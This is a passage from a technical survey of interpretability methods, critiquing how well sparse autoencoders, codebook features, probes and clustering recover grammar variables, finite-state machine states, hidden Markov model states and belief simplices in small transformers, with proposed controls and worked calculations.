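One possible explanation is that the dictionary has latents for finer categories. Suppose nouns make up 30% of the tokens and half of them are subjects. A latent active on exactly the subject nouns would have a correlation of only 0.64 with "noun". Someone looking for a noun latent might reject it, even though it would be more impressive than a noun latent because identifying subjects depends on context. Menon and colleagues report no score for subject or object, so this explanation is a guess.

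### What the list leaves open

| Variable | Latents listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 depth | 11 or more; a mixture of levels 0 and 1 | exact depth, other thresholds |
| Dyck-2 stack | no open bracket of a given type | top of the stack, order of the brackets |
| Finished groups in Dyck-2 | none | every value |
| Expr counter | 0 (as "last token") and 1 | 2 and above |
| Expr arity | none | all four values |
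| English word class | verbs, adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions | nouns, pronouns |
| Subject or object | none | both values |
| Role of a conjunction | none | both values |

A latent's absence from the list is weak evidence that the dictionaries lack it. Menon and colleagues were searching for matches, and the list contains only those they found. They don't report which explanations they tried without success, how many latents they couldn't explain, or how many dictionaries contained each match. The list has also grown since an earlier version of the paper, which had eight latents and lacked the two empty-stack latents.

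A search can also make a dictionary look better than it is. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs fitted to artificial data with 256 known features. It scores every feature in every SAE, using definitions fixed in advance. In 44 of the SAEs, at least one feature had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so a search would have found a near-perfect match. But no SAE recovered all 256 features, and even in the best of the ten settings, the SAEs matched an average of 3.6% of them, or about nine.

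### A census of variables and latents

Determining which grammar variables the latents cover requires scoring every value of every variable, including those with no known matching latent. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this for a transformer trained on a Dyck language or a PCFG. The closest is *Projecting Assumptions*, which scores latents by word class across four encoders but doesn't cover depth, counters or grammatical role.

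The program that generates the strings can label each token with its depth, whether that depth exceeds each threshold, the top of the stack, the counter, the word class and the grammatical role. The labels should also cover rival explanations, such as the current token, the position, and depth divided by position. Scoring 1,024 latents against 100 labels means computing about 100,000 scores, which takes little compute.

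**Single latents and groups.** For each label, the experimenter records the best single latent and the best groups of two, four and eight, using a small regression to combine the values in each group. Groups matter because a variable can be present without having a latent of its own. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of place cells in the hippocampus. Each cell fires in one region of space, and the pattern of active cells represents the animal's location. Fifteen latents, each with its own depth threshold, would represent depth in a similar way. Scoring on fresh strings matters even more for groups than for single latents, because larger groups have more chances to fit noise.

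**A probe as the ceiling.** A probe on the full activations shows how much of the variable the model holds at that point. If b is the score from the current token and position alone, p the probe's score and s the score of a latent or group, a useful summary is

coverage = (s − b) ÷ (p − b).

Suppose b is 0.30, p is 0.90, the best single latent scores 0.50 and the best four together score 0.85. Coverage is then 0.33 for one latent and 0.92 for four, which indicates fragmentation. If the best eight still scored 0.50, the dictionary would have missed most of the variable. If p were barely above b, there would be little for the dictionary to find. For word class, b is close to 1, so the formula correctly leaves almost nothing to measure. Coverage can exceed 1 because latents are nonlinear functions of the activations and may together do better than a linear probe. A small nonlinear probe is therefore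 a useful second ceiling.

Menon and colleagues report no such ceiling, and we can't assume it is high. Sharma and colleagues found that a linear probe explained 44% of the variance in depth in their base model and between 71% and 89% in models trained on harder versions of the language. All of these models were at least 98% accurate on brackets whose partner was ten or more tokens away, so a dictionary with a poor depth latent might accurately describe a model that predicts well. The 44% figure also makes the probe look less accurate than it was. Its mean squared error was 0.60, so it was typically off by about 0.8 of a level, and the share of variance was low partly because depth varied little in that data. Reporting errors in levels as well would make the probe's accuracy clearer.

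The ceiling needs its own control, because a flexible probe can memorise. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025), probes read depth accurately from models of Dyck-1, which has a single bracket type, but scored close to chance on a control task designed to reveal memorisation. Depth probes did even better on models of Shuffle languages, in which several bracket types nest independently and the model needs a separate counter for each. The paper attributes this to each counter changing less often when there are more of them. If so, a high score may partly reflect how rarely the variable changes, and it would be worth separately scoring the tokens where the value has just changed.

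Claiming that a latent is absent requires training many dictionaries. If 20 training runs with the same settings produce no match, the true share of runs that would produce one could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, according to the bounds in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. With 200 runs and no match, the bound falls to 1.5%.

The same scores can also show how many latents match none of the listed variables. In a thesis on a transformer trained to play a game, Zhang (2026) used decision trees to predict when each latent is active from yes-or-no statements about the state of the game. A single tree fully explained more than 70% of the latents, but 13% to 20% could not be adequately described with the available statements. In a model trained on a grammar, unmatched latents could reveal a variable that the experimenter forgot to list, such as the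 number of finished groups in Dyck-2.

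## Recovering the states of finite-state machines and hidden Markov models

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by set rules. Its state should be an easier target for a dictionary than bracket depth or a counter, because it is one label with a known list of values. In one study, a network learned internal codes that identified the states with 97% precision, but in another, an SAE did not help recover the states of a hidden Markov model. The studies used different methods and different processes. The tokens reveal the state in the first study's process but give only partial evidence of it in the second's.

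### Building the dictionary into the model

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) changed a trained transformer so that some of its activations had to be sums of dictionary entries, whereas an SAE describes a trained model without changing it. The method inserted codebooks, which are lists of thousands of vectors called codes. Each attention head got its own codebook, and in most versions each perceptron did too. A codebook compares an activation a with every code c by cosine similarity, a·c ÷ (‖a‖‖c‖), and replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes.

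Unlike the latents of an SAE, a code has no activation value and is either in the sum at its full length or absent. With k = 1, two activations that have the same nearest code become identical from that point on. A choice among 10,000 codes carries at most 14 bits of information, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers. That is more than enough to identify one of 100 states, which takes fewer than 7 bits. The codebooks restrict only what the heads and perceptrons add to the residual stream, so the stream itself does not become discrete.

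Tamkin and colleagues then trained the whole network further on the next-token loss plus the squared error between each codebook's input and output. The squared error updates only the codes, pulling them towards the activations, while the next-token loss updates the rest of the network, which can adapt to the codes.

### A hundred states written in digits

To test with known states, Tamkin and colleagues built a dataset called TokFSM from a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state leads to ten randomly chosen others with equal probability. The transformer receives the numbers one digit at a time, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes the tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. It therefore has to combine two tokens to identify a state. The vocabulary has only ten tokens, so a simple word detector, which could pass for a word class in English, isn't enough.

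The lowest possible loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats per state, or about 1.15 per digit, because each new state is one of ten equally likely options. The table gives the loss of the four-layer transformers and the share of transitions in their generated sequences that are valid in the finite-state machine.

| Codebooks | Codes used at a time (k) | Loss (nats) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
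| Attention only | 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and perceptrons | 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and perceptrons | 4 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and perceptrons | 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and perceptrons | 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the model in the third row, which has the tightest bottleneck and the worst performance. More than a third of its transitions are ones the machine never makes, so it has not fully learned the machine. It still does far better than choosing states at random, which would give 10% valid transitions.

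### How the codes line up with states

In the last three of the four perceptron layers, Tamkin and colleagues found what they call state codes, which are active on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 of 40. Other codes are active on a particular first digit, but only when it follows a particular state, such as a 5 after 40. The machine allows 686 such combinations of a state and a digit.

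The state codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%. For each code, Tamkin and colleagues also searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall, and these neurons averaged 70.5%. Each perceptron layer has only 128 neurons for several hundred combinations, too few for each combination to have its own, but the codebook has enough codes to separate them.

Precision alone doesn't establish that a code matches a state. Even if a code has perfect precision, its state could be fragmented, with that code active on only a few visits and other codes covering the rest. States can also share a code. Stanford AI Lab's *codebook features*, a short summary of the work, states that almost every state has a separate code, but the paper's appendix reports that in many cases several states activate the same one.

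The four perceptron codebooks had 10,000 codes each but used only 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 of them. In this architecture the first perceptron receives only the current digit, so 11 codes are about what one would expect. The last uses 247 codes for 100 states and 686 combinations, so some combinations must share a code. Tamkin and colleagues found that the share of codes tied to a single state or combination falls in the later layers, and that combinations with the same code tend to have similar next-token probabilities. They suggest that the later layers shift from identifying the state to predicting the next token.

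An ideal predictor would also do some of this merging. Suppose 59 is the only state starting with 5 that can follow either 40 or 87. If a 5 comes after either one, the observer knows that the next state is 59, and everything from then on has the same probabilities in both cases. With ten distinct random successors per state, about 60% of the combinations leave only one possible next state. If a code is scored as impure whenever it covers two combinations, many of these correct merges would count as faults. It would be better to group the combinations by the belief they produce and score the codes against those groups.

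### Swapping one state for another

Because the model uses one code at a time, testing whether the codes matter is simple. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active code with a code for a different state and let the model finish its computation. They measured the distance between the new next-token distribution and the one for the target state, scaled so that the distance before the swap was 1, and averaged it over 500 random transitions.

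Swapping the state codes in the perceptron layers moved the model's prediction most of the way to the prediction for the target state. Swapping the codes for a state plus a digit made the two predicted distributions almost identical. Changing a single perceptron layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so several perceptron layers hold the state information. An experimenter who changed only one layer might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the state.

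The bottleneck makes this intervention unusually clean because the replacement is a vector that the later layers received many times in training, always with the same magnitude. With an SAE, the experimenter has to choose a value for the latent, and the resulting activation may be unlike any the model normally produces.

### The network had to change to fit its codes

Tamkin and colleagues compared three ways of training codebooks on the attention heads only, which helps to show how much of this success comes from the original transformer. When they trained the whole network along with the codes, 96.4% of the transitions were valid. When they froze the network and trained only the codes, the figure fell to 58.5% if the codes were trained on the next-token loss, and to 43.4% if they were trained only to reconstruct the network's activations, which is closest to what an SAE does.

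So the activations fit a codebook of a few reusable points only because of further training. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network. The 97.1% result is good evidence that a transformer can use discrete codes for states, but it doesn't show how an ordinary transformer represents the same machine.

Single neurons are also a weak baseline, because a network can spread a state over many of them. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that sets of neurons in the late MLP layers identify each state with nearly 100% accuracy in models that write out intermediate steps. A linear probe and an SAE on the original TokFSM transformer would have been more useful comparisons.

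A discrete bottleneck does not guarantee readable codes either. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) tested a related method on agents in Crafter, a survival game, and found that the codes were inconsistent and not reliably unique. This may be partly because the states of a survival game are much less tidy than those of TokFSM.

### Recovering transitions from a hidden Markov model

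In *Markovian Circuit Tracing for Transformer State Dynamics*, X (2026) tried to recover states from a transformer's activations without modifying the transformer. The method first uses K-means to sort the activations into a chosen number of clusters, each centered on its own average. Each activation is then replaced by its cluster label, and counting how often one label follows another gives an estimated transition matrix. X uses the true states to match clusters to states, then compares each row of the estimated matrix with the true row by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

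The measure heavily penalizes labels that are only mostly right. Suppose a two-state machine stays in its current state 90% of the time, and the labels are correct 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two consecutive labels then agree only 64% of the time, because a single wrong label usually looks like a change of state. The KL divergence from the true row is 0.17, compared with 0.37 for completely random labels, so the 80% correct labels remove only about half of the error.

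The revised paper uses the process described earlier, with four hidden states and six tokens, in its easy, medium and hard versions, for 15 runs in total. It repeats the analysis on untrained transformers, on shuffled data, and on SAE latents instead of raw activations. Lower numbers are better.

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled | SAE on trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.117 |
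| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.258 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.416 |

In the easy version, the trained model's score is less than a third of the shuffled one, but random weights achieve 98% of that improvement, so little of it depends on training. Each state is much more likely to emit one particular token, and even a random embedding gives different tokens different vectors, so clusters that do little more than sort the tokens would match the states fairly well.

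In the hard version, the tokens carry little information about the state, and the trained model does no better than the untrained model or the shuffled data. Training produces a visible gain only in the medium version, where the untrained model achieves about 63% of the trained model's improvement over shuffled data.

A low KL divergence can also come from a process with nothing to recover. Another version of the paper covers six families of HMMs, one of which moves almost uniformly at random between four states. Clusters of activations from the transformer trained on this family had a KL divergence of 0.027, the best in the study, but matched the true state only 25.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The divergence was low because any labels that change at random produce a nearly uniform transition matrix. Clusters of the exact beliefs had a worse KL divergence, 0.067, even though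 those beliefs contain far more information about the state.

### Probes that learn little from context

The belief probe has the same weakness as the clusters. In the revised version, it did no better on trained models than on untrained ones or on the last four tokens. In the easy family of the six-family version, the probe's KL divergence from the ideal belief was 0.768 at the embedding and 0.772 after the last of the two blocks. The embedding contains only the current token and its position, so attention seems to have added nothing, although the model's loss was within 0.03 nats of the floor.

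The probe itself may be at fault. In the family with nearly uniform transitions, past tokens are almost useless, so the ideal belief about the current state depends almost entirely on the current token. A linear probe on the embedding should recover this belief almost perfectly, but its KL divergence was 0.334, and a probe that always gave the same answer would score at most about 0.40. One would expect this result if each activation had been paired with the belief one step later, after a token the model had not yet read. Whatever the cause, these probe scores are poor evidence about what the transformers represent. Other studies can easily run the same check by including a process in which the current token determines the belief and confirming that the probe recovers it.

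### State forcing

X also intervened on the activations. If an observer knew that the process was in state i, the correct next-token distribution would follow directly from row i of the transition matrix and the emission probabilities. State forcing replaces the activation at one position with the average activation of the cluster matched to state i. The experimenter then compares the model's output with that exact target. Averaged over the six families, the results were:

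| Replacement activation | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.196 |
| Average of the matched cluster | 0.053 |
| Average over positions with the true state i | 0.074 |
| Average of all clusters | 0.147 |
| Random vector | 0.167 |
| Average of a wrong cluster | 0.206 |

The matched cluster beats every control, including the average that uses the true hidden states. Beating that average makes sense if the transformer tracks beliefs about the hidden state. When the process is in state i, the tokens are often better evidence for another state, so the average over those positions mixes confident beliefs with mistaken ones. A cluster groups positions that the model represents similarly, so its average can be closer to certainty about one state.

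X presents this as the strongest result of the six-family version, but the replacement happens after the last block, where only a normalisation step and the output map remain. The patched prediction is therefore the same whatever tokens came before. So the test can establish that the clusters correspond to sensible predictions, but not that the transformer moves from one state to the next internally.

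Swapping activations can be a more demanding test of the model when done after an early block. The experimenter replaces an activation from one sequence with an activation from a second, then checks whether the prediction moves towards the one an ideal observer of the second sequence would make. Unlike a cluster average, the swapped vector is one the model produced, and the ideal observer's belief about the hidden state is known rather than assumed to be certain. Attention in the later block can still use the first sequence's tokens, so a partial effect wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the belief. A useful control is to swap in an activation from a sequence with a similar belief but different recent tokens.

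### How much the negative SAE result shows

The SAE in the revised version had 128 latents and one sparsity setting. X trained it for two passes over about 19,000 activations, or 38,000 examples in total. With batches of 256, that would be about 150 updates. Levinson, who fitted SAEs to a transformer trained on several processes in parallel, used 256 latents and 20,000 updates on freshly generated sequences. Even with two activations per update, Levinson's total would exceed X's. Levinson also tried 13 values of k between 3 and 25. The best setting overall was 12, while the best for one type of process was 3, so a single setting could easily have missed both.

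X computes its scores from clusters of latent activations rather than from individual latents, which could hide a latent that matches a state perfectly. Suppose one latent is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, while another varies from 0 to 10 with the position in the sequence. K-means uses squared distances, so it would group the activations mainly by position, and the transition matrix would look wrong. Checking each latent separately, as Menon and colleagues did for grammars, would find the one that matches state 2.

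The three versions of the process also differ in how informative they are about the SAE. In the easy version, the SAE has almost nothing to improve, because an untrained model already does nearly as well. In the hard version, clustering found no learned structure in the raw activations, so the SAE's score of 0.416 is weak evidence about what it missed. In the medium version, the most informative of the three, the SAE scored 0.258 and the raw activations scored 0.221. That gap of 0.037 is not large, given that the standard deviation between runs of the same family in the six-family version was between 0.013 and 0.045, although part of that variation came from drawing new emission probabilities for each run.

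The experiment shows only that replacing activations with the latents of one lightly trained SAE did not make K-means better at recovering transitions. This is useful because one might have hoped that sparsity would sharpen the clusters automatically. It is not evidence that SAEs can't recover the states, and it is even weaker evidence about beliefs.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from the medium version, or from another process where training clearly improves on random weights and on recent tokens. The experimenter should train the SAEs until their loss levels off, across a full sweep of settings, and fit the same SAEs to untrained transformers. X's table has an untrained column for raw activations but not for SAE latents, so it can't show how much of the SAE's score comes from the tokens.

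The choice of target matters at least as much as the training. Even an ideal observer often guesses the wrong hidden state, so the state this observer considers most likely is a better discrete label than the true hidden state. The tokens fully determine this label, so a latent could match it every time.

Transition matrices should count for less in the evaluation. Even clusters of the exact beliefs had an average KL divergence of 0.208 in the six-state family and 0.565 in the family with ambiguous tokens. The second figure is worse than the 0.441 for clusters of the transformer's activations, though with a very large spread between runs. A dictionary could therefore recover the beliefs perfectly and still get a bad score. Regressing the belief directly on small groups of latents avoids this problem.

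### When to look for states and when for beliefs

TokFSM and the HMMs are similar in that both can be described by an ideal observer's beliefs about the state. In TokFSM, the observer is certain of the state after every second digit. After a first digit, the belief is spread over the possible next states that start with it. Apart from the beginning of a sequence, the observer can hold at most 100 + 686 = 786 different beliefs, so a codebook with thousands of entries has room for all of them. The codes that Tamkin and colleagues describe as marking a state plus a digit are, in effect, codes for uncertain beliefs. These beliefs look discrete because the process allows only a limited number of them.

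In X's process, the belief rarely settles on one state. Even in the easy version, the most likely state has an average probability of only 0.557, which equals the ideal observer's accuracy. The activations contain only evidence for and against four possible states, so even a perfect dictionary would find no label for the true one. A single code can only approximate this evidence, by representing a region of similar beliefs. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that codes are poorly suited to graded quantities, although a network could combine several codes to express them.

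Before training anything, the experimenter can choose between the discrete state and the belief as the target by running the belief update on a sample of sequences and recording the largest state probability at each position. If this probability is nearly always close to 1, the discrete state is a sensible target, and single latents should be able to match it. If it is often well below 1, the belief is the better target, and a latent that looks like a poor state detector may accurately represent part of the belief.

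The list of states should also include only those that a model can learn from its training data. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) reconstructs finite-state machines from the behaviour of transformers. It reports that models trained only on valid strings do not learn the "garbage" state, which a machine enters once a string breaks the language's rules.

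Adding noise to TokFSM would gradually turn it into a hidden Markov model. As random digits replaced 1%, 5% and then 20% of the true ones, an observer would become less certain of the state, while the machine and its 100 states stayed the same. Fitting dictionaries at each noise level and scoring them against both states and beliefs would separate the effect of the process from the effect of the method, which the two existing studies can't do.

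## Recovering belief states

Beliefs are harder for a dictionary to recover than word classes or the states of a deterministic machine, because a belief is a set of probabilities that all matter at once, while sparsity penalizes every active latent. The evidence is also limited because, as of late 2026, the toy model in Levinson's paper appears to be the only published test of a dictionary on a transformer trained on Mess3 processes.

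### Why sparsity rewards tiling

A small calculation shows the problem. It is an illustration, not a result from a trained model. Suppose a transformer represents a belief over three hidden states with three directions at right angles, one for each corner (or vertex) of the triangle, and adds them up in proportion to the probabilities. The belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) then has a squared norm of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the dictionary has one latent per direction, the error depends on how many of them it may keep:

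| Latents kept | Squared norm left out | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 + 0.04 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 11% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |

An extra latent that points at this belief reconstructs it alone and also works well for similar beliefs. For (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), it leaves 5% unexplained, while the best two vertex latents leave 11%. So if only one or two latents can be active, spreading many such latents over the triangle, each covering the beliefs near it, reduces the reconstruction error. This tiling lowers the training loss even though three latents could describe every belief exactly.

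An L1 penalty creates the same incentive. With decoder directions of length 1, the values of the three vertex latents sum to 1. The single latent gives the same reconstruction with a value of √0.38, or about 0.62, so its penalty is 38% lower.

The SAE's offset vector weakens the incentive. If the offset equals the activation for the uniform belief, the latents only have to represent the difference from it, which lies in a plane. For the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), subtracting the smallest probability from all three leaves (0.3, 0.1, 0), so two vertex latents with activations 0.3 and 0.1 reproduce the difference exactly. Two active vertex latents are enough for any belief in the triangle, but one is often not. For the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0), the best single vertex latent leaves 75% of the squared difference unexplained, while a latent that points halfway between the two corners leaves none.

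Recovery therefore depends heavily on the number of active latents per belief. When five processes run in parallel, each with a two-dimensional belief, ten active latents can represent all five beliefs exactly. With fewer than ten, the dictionary has to tile, merge beliefs or leave some out.

### Levinson's pipeline

Levinson wanted a procedure for finding belief geometries in a large language model, and first tried it on the five-part process, which has three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk components. The transformer had three layers, four heads, a 128-dimensional residual stream and a context of 16 tokens. It predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing among the 432 tokens.

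Levinson describes this model as far from saturation, but accuracy alone can't establish that. Even an observer who knew the hidden states of all three Mess3 components would predict all three of their sub-tokens correctly only about 46% of the time, and would still have to guess two other sub-tokens with four possible values each. The ideal accuracy could therefore be well below 46%, so testing the claim would require comparing the model's loss with the exact minimum achievable loss.

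The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Fit the dictionaries.** Levinson fitted 256-latent TopK SAEs to each layer, at 13 values of k.
2. **Group the latents.** K-subspace clustering sorts the decoder directions into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. It resembles K-means but uses a plane or a larger subspace where K-means uses a central point. The algorithm assigns each direction to the subspace that fits it best, refits the subspaces, and repeats. Levinson started it from directions that were spread as widely as possible.
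3. **Fit a simplex to each group.** The procedure sets all latents outside the group to zero and adds up what remains, which gives the group's contribution to each activation. AANet, an autoencoder, then looks for a few extreme points such that every contribution is approximately a weighted average of them. The weights are positive and sum to 1, like probabilities, and are called barycentric coordinates. Because its encoder and decoder are nonlinear, AANet can also fit a curved triangle.
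4. **Choose the number of vertices.** Levinson fitted AANet with two to five vertices and looked for an elbow, the point after which another vertex barely reduces the error.

For the Mess3 groups, the elbow was consistently at three vertices, which is correct. It can't have identified the right simplex dimension for the Bloch Walks, although according to the main text it did so for every component. Bloch Walk beliefs fill a disk, which has no corners, so no number of vertices is correct. The largest triangle inside a disk covers 41% of its area, and the largest pentagon covers 76%.

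To score the groups, Levinson used linear regression to predict each component's belief from each group on held-out data, and assigned the group to the component it predicted best. In the best setting (k = 12, six groups, layer 1), all five components had a group of their own:

| Component | R² |
|---|---|
| Mess3, first | 0.893 |
| Mess3, second | 0.719 |
| Mess3, third | 0.314 |
| Bloch Walk, first | 0.551 |
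| Bloch Walk, second | 0.577 |
| Mean | 0.61 |

The sixth group matched no component, and Levinson labels it noise.

The groups matched five different components, which is encouraging because neither the SAE nor the clustering had any information about them. But the recovery wasn't entirely unsupervised, because Levinson picked the best result from at least 39 dictionaries, and identifying the best one requires the true beliefs. Knowing that there are five components may also have influenced the choice of six groups. Held-out data protects the regression from overfitting, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best setting.

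The scores also need a comparison with scores from random groups. With 256 latents in six groups, the average group has about 43. If many latents respond to several components, 43 random latents might predict each belief fairly well. Levinson built random groups as a control for the language model but reports none for the toy model.

### What single latents respond to

Levinson shows two latents from the group with the highest score. One is active near the top corner of each Mess3 triangle and at the centres of the two disks. The other is active near the bottom corners of the triangles and around the rims of the disks. Levinson concludes that the two cover complementary regions of the same geometry.

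Capture could produce a similar picture. Two latents with opposite decoder directions, one active when the top state is likely and the other when it is unlikely, would together encode one coordinate of the belief. To distinguish capture from tiling, one could reconstruct the belief from the best two latents, then the best three, and so on. If three latents did nearly as well as all 43, the dictionary would have captured the triangle.

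The R² of a whole group can't answer the question, because tiles can also produce a high R². Suppose beliefs fill a triangle evenly and a dictionary divides it into n equal smaller triangles, each with a latent that is either on or off. The regression then explains 1 − 1/n of the variance. With nine tiles, R² would be 0.89, almost exactly the value for the best group.

These latents more clearly merge variables, since each responds to several independent components. Levinson's explanation is that the transformer encodes several components along the same directions. The evidence is a set of plots of the activations' principal components (the directions of greatest variance), each of which separates the sub-tokens of more than one component.

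However, such plots would look the same if the components had separate directions. Suppose components A and B use perpendicular directions with equal variance. Every direction in the plane of A and B then has the same variance, so the principal components can be any two perpendicular directions in that plane, including two that each mix A and B. Shai and colleagues used a better test in their 2026 experiments on a nearly identical process. They varied one component while holding the others fixed, and found little overlap. Levinson's transformer may have been different, but the simplest explanation is that the dictionary caused at least some of the merging.

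A low k would encourage merging. At k = 3, which Levinson found best for recovering Mess3, only three latents are active to represent five beliefs, so a latent aligned with a common combination of two beliefs reduces the error on both. The best overall setting, k = 12, is just above the ten latents needed to represent all five beliefs, although the activations also contain other information.

### The missing ceiling

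The score of 0.314 could mean that the transformer barely represents the component, that the dictionary failed to capture it, or that the clustering step split its latents across clusters. A linear probe on the full activations would help distinguish these explanations, but Levinson reports neither such a probe nor an untrained control.

We can still calculate a useful lower bound. Suppose a regression uses only the current sub-token of a Mess3 component. Its best prediction is a probability of α for the matching state and (1 − α)/2 for each of the others. Those predictions have a total variance of (3α − 1)²/6. The variance of the true belief can't exceed 2/3, which it would reach only if the observer were always certain. The current sub-token alone therefore explains at least

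(3α − 1)² ÷ 4

of the variance in the belief. For Levinson's three values of α, this is:

| α | Minimum R² from the current sub-token |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 |

A regression on one sub-token would have done about twice as well or better on whichever component scored 0.314. If the components are numbered in the order Levinson lists their parameters, the second group also falls just short of its bound, and only the first group beats its bound. The average score of 0.61 over five components is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

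Levinson's plots show that the activations clearly separate the sub-tokens of all five components, so a probe on those activations should at least come close to the same bound for each Mess3 component. Most of the missing information about the worst component was therefore available to the SAE. Predicting the belief from all 256 latents at once would show whether the SAE or the clustering step discarded that information.

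### How high the ceiling should be

Levinson's mean of 0.61 is lower than the R² of about 0.985 that Ray and colleagues obtained for a mixture of two Mess3 processes, but the difference may not be due to the dictionary. Ray and colleagues used a different process and a different transformer, and linear recovery is not always so good. X's probes reached between 0.78 and 0.93 on four-state processes, and Jerpelea's best layer reached 0.49 for a variable hidden in ordinary text.

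Two models trained on the same process for different lengths of time can differ in how accurately their belief states can be recovered. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as the original study. The belief probe's error kept falling, roughly as a power law, long after the models had learned the basic triangle. In a single run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and began to level off, perhaps because the transformer was converging on a representation slightly different from the ideal belief.

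The layer also matters, because Levinson's best result came from layer 1, where the belief may still have the kind of distortion that Piotrowski and colleagues found after attention. This distortion would lower even a perfect dictionary's score against the ideal belief.

A near-perfect probe can also set the ceiling too high. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examined the Mess3 transformer from the 2024 study of Shai and colleagues. They worked out the weight that a regression places on each principal component of the activations:

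weight = covariance with the belief ÷ (variance along the component + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight, because the regression divides by a number close to zero. In this transformer, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight. The resulting probe read the belief almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the model's output.

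Ignoring such a component adds almost nothing to an SAE's reconstruction error, so the SAE gains little by representing it. An unpenalised probe can therefore set a ceiling that no dictionary could reach, based on information that the model may not use. The penalised probe that Emneby and colleagues recommend had an error about 42 times larger than the unpenalised probe's, but by the variance bound above it still explained at least 97% of the variance in the belief. The correction to the ceiling is therefore small for a transformer trained on one Mess3 process. It could be larger when five processes share the same activations, so the experimenter should use a penalised probe there as well.

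### The barycentric test

Ordinary text provides no true belief states to score against, so Levinson designed a test that uses only the model's own predictions. The test measures whether the mixture coordinates fitted by AANet predict the next token better than the best single latent in the group.

The test uses the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities vary most across the samples. For each token, one linear regression predicts the log-probability from all the barycentric coordinates, and a separate regression for each latent predicts it from that latent alone. Five-fold cross-validation gives an R² for each regression. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then pairs the coordinates' R² with the best latent's R² for each token and checks whether one tends to be larger. Levinson runs this comparison separately on samples near the vertices and samples in the interior.

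If a group of latents only looks like a simplex, one latent may already contain everything useful for prediction, but if the model really represents a mixture, the coordinates should add predictive information. Levinson reports this test only for Gemma-2-9B, where some groups passed, and not for the toy model, where the right answer is known.

That calibration matters because a group of latents can pass without representing a belief. Suppose a label has three equally common values, with one latent for each and no mixtures, and some token has log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 under the three values. The best single latent separates one value from the other two and predicts the log-probability with an R² of 0.75. The three coordinates together identify the value and get an R² of 1, so the group passes even though it represents three separate categories. Levinson's interior samples are meant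 to be a stricter test, but they help only if a sample that AANet places in the interior really is a mixture.

In Mess3, the test can also reject a dictionary that captures the belief exactly. The probability that the next token is 0 depends only on the belief in state 0, because states 1 and 2 are equally likely to emit that token. Suppose three latents have values equal to the three belief probabilities. The latent for state 0 then predicts token 0 as well as all three coordinates do, and the same holds for the other tokens, so the group fails. If many latents each covered a small part of the belief triangle instead, no single latent would predict well, the coordinates would predict much better, and the group would pass.

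The test is therefore good at rejecting groups in which one latent provides all the predictive information, but passing it doesn't rule out tiling in the sense used here. Two more comparisons would make the test more informative: predicting the token from the nearest vertex alone, to check whether intermediate positions matter, and predicting it from all the latents in the group, to check whether the simplex loses information in the latents.

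### When dictionaries capture a shape

Bhalla and colleagues studied whether sparse dictionaries capture or tile shapes in general. They placed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres, disks and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of points from a few of these shapes. They fitted TopK dictionaries with 512 latents to these activations and measured how well a small group of latents could reconstruct each shape.

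Capture was best at about four active latents. With fewer, the dictionary split the shapes into separate regions, as in the triangle example, and with more, it spread them over many redundant latents. Extra active latents do no harm in the triangle example, but they did here, so raising k until tiling is no longer necessary doesn't guarantee capture.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that certain conditions guarantee capture. For a two-dimensional shape, one condition is that every pair of decoder directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/3. A fine tiling cannot meet this condition, because tiles that share a plane have to point in similar directions. The proof also assumes an ideal method for choosing the active latents, which a trained encoder may not match.

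Five types of SAE trained on one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed no compact capture. When latents were chosen one at a time to reconstruct the shapes for concepts such as days, colours and years, the reconstructions kept improving well beyond the number of latents that each shape's dimension would require. Among the latents for years, some responded to the final digit and were active once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

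Tiling could also explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. A triangle has no natural set of tiles, so two runs can divide it in different places and describe it equally well. Experimenters using a testbed should therefore compare how well the groups of latents from each run reconstruct the belief, as well as checking whether the latents match one to one.

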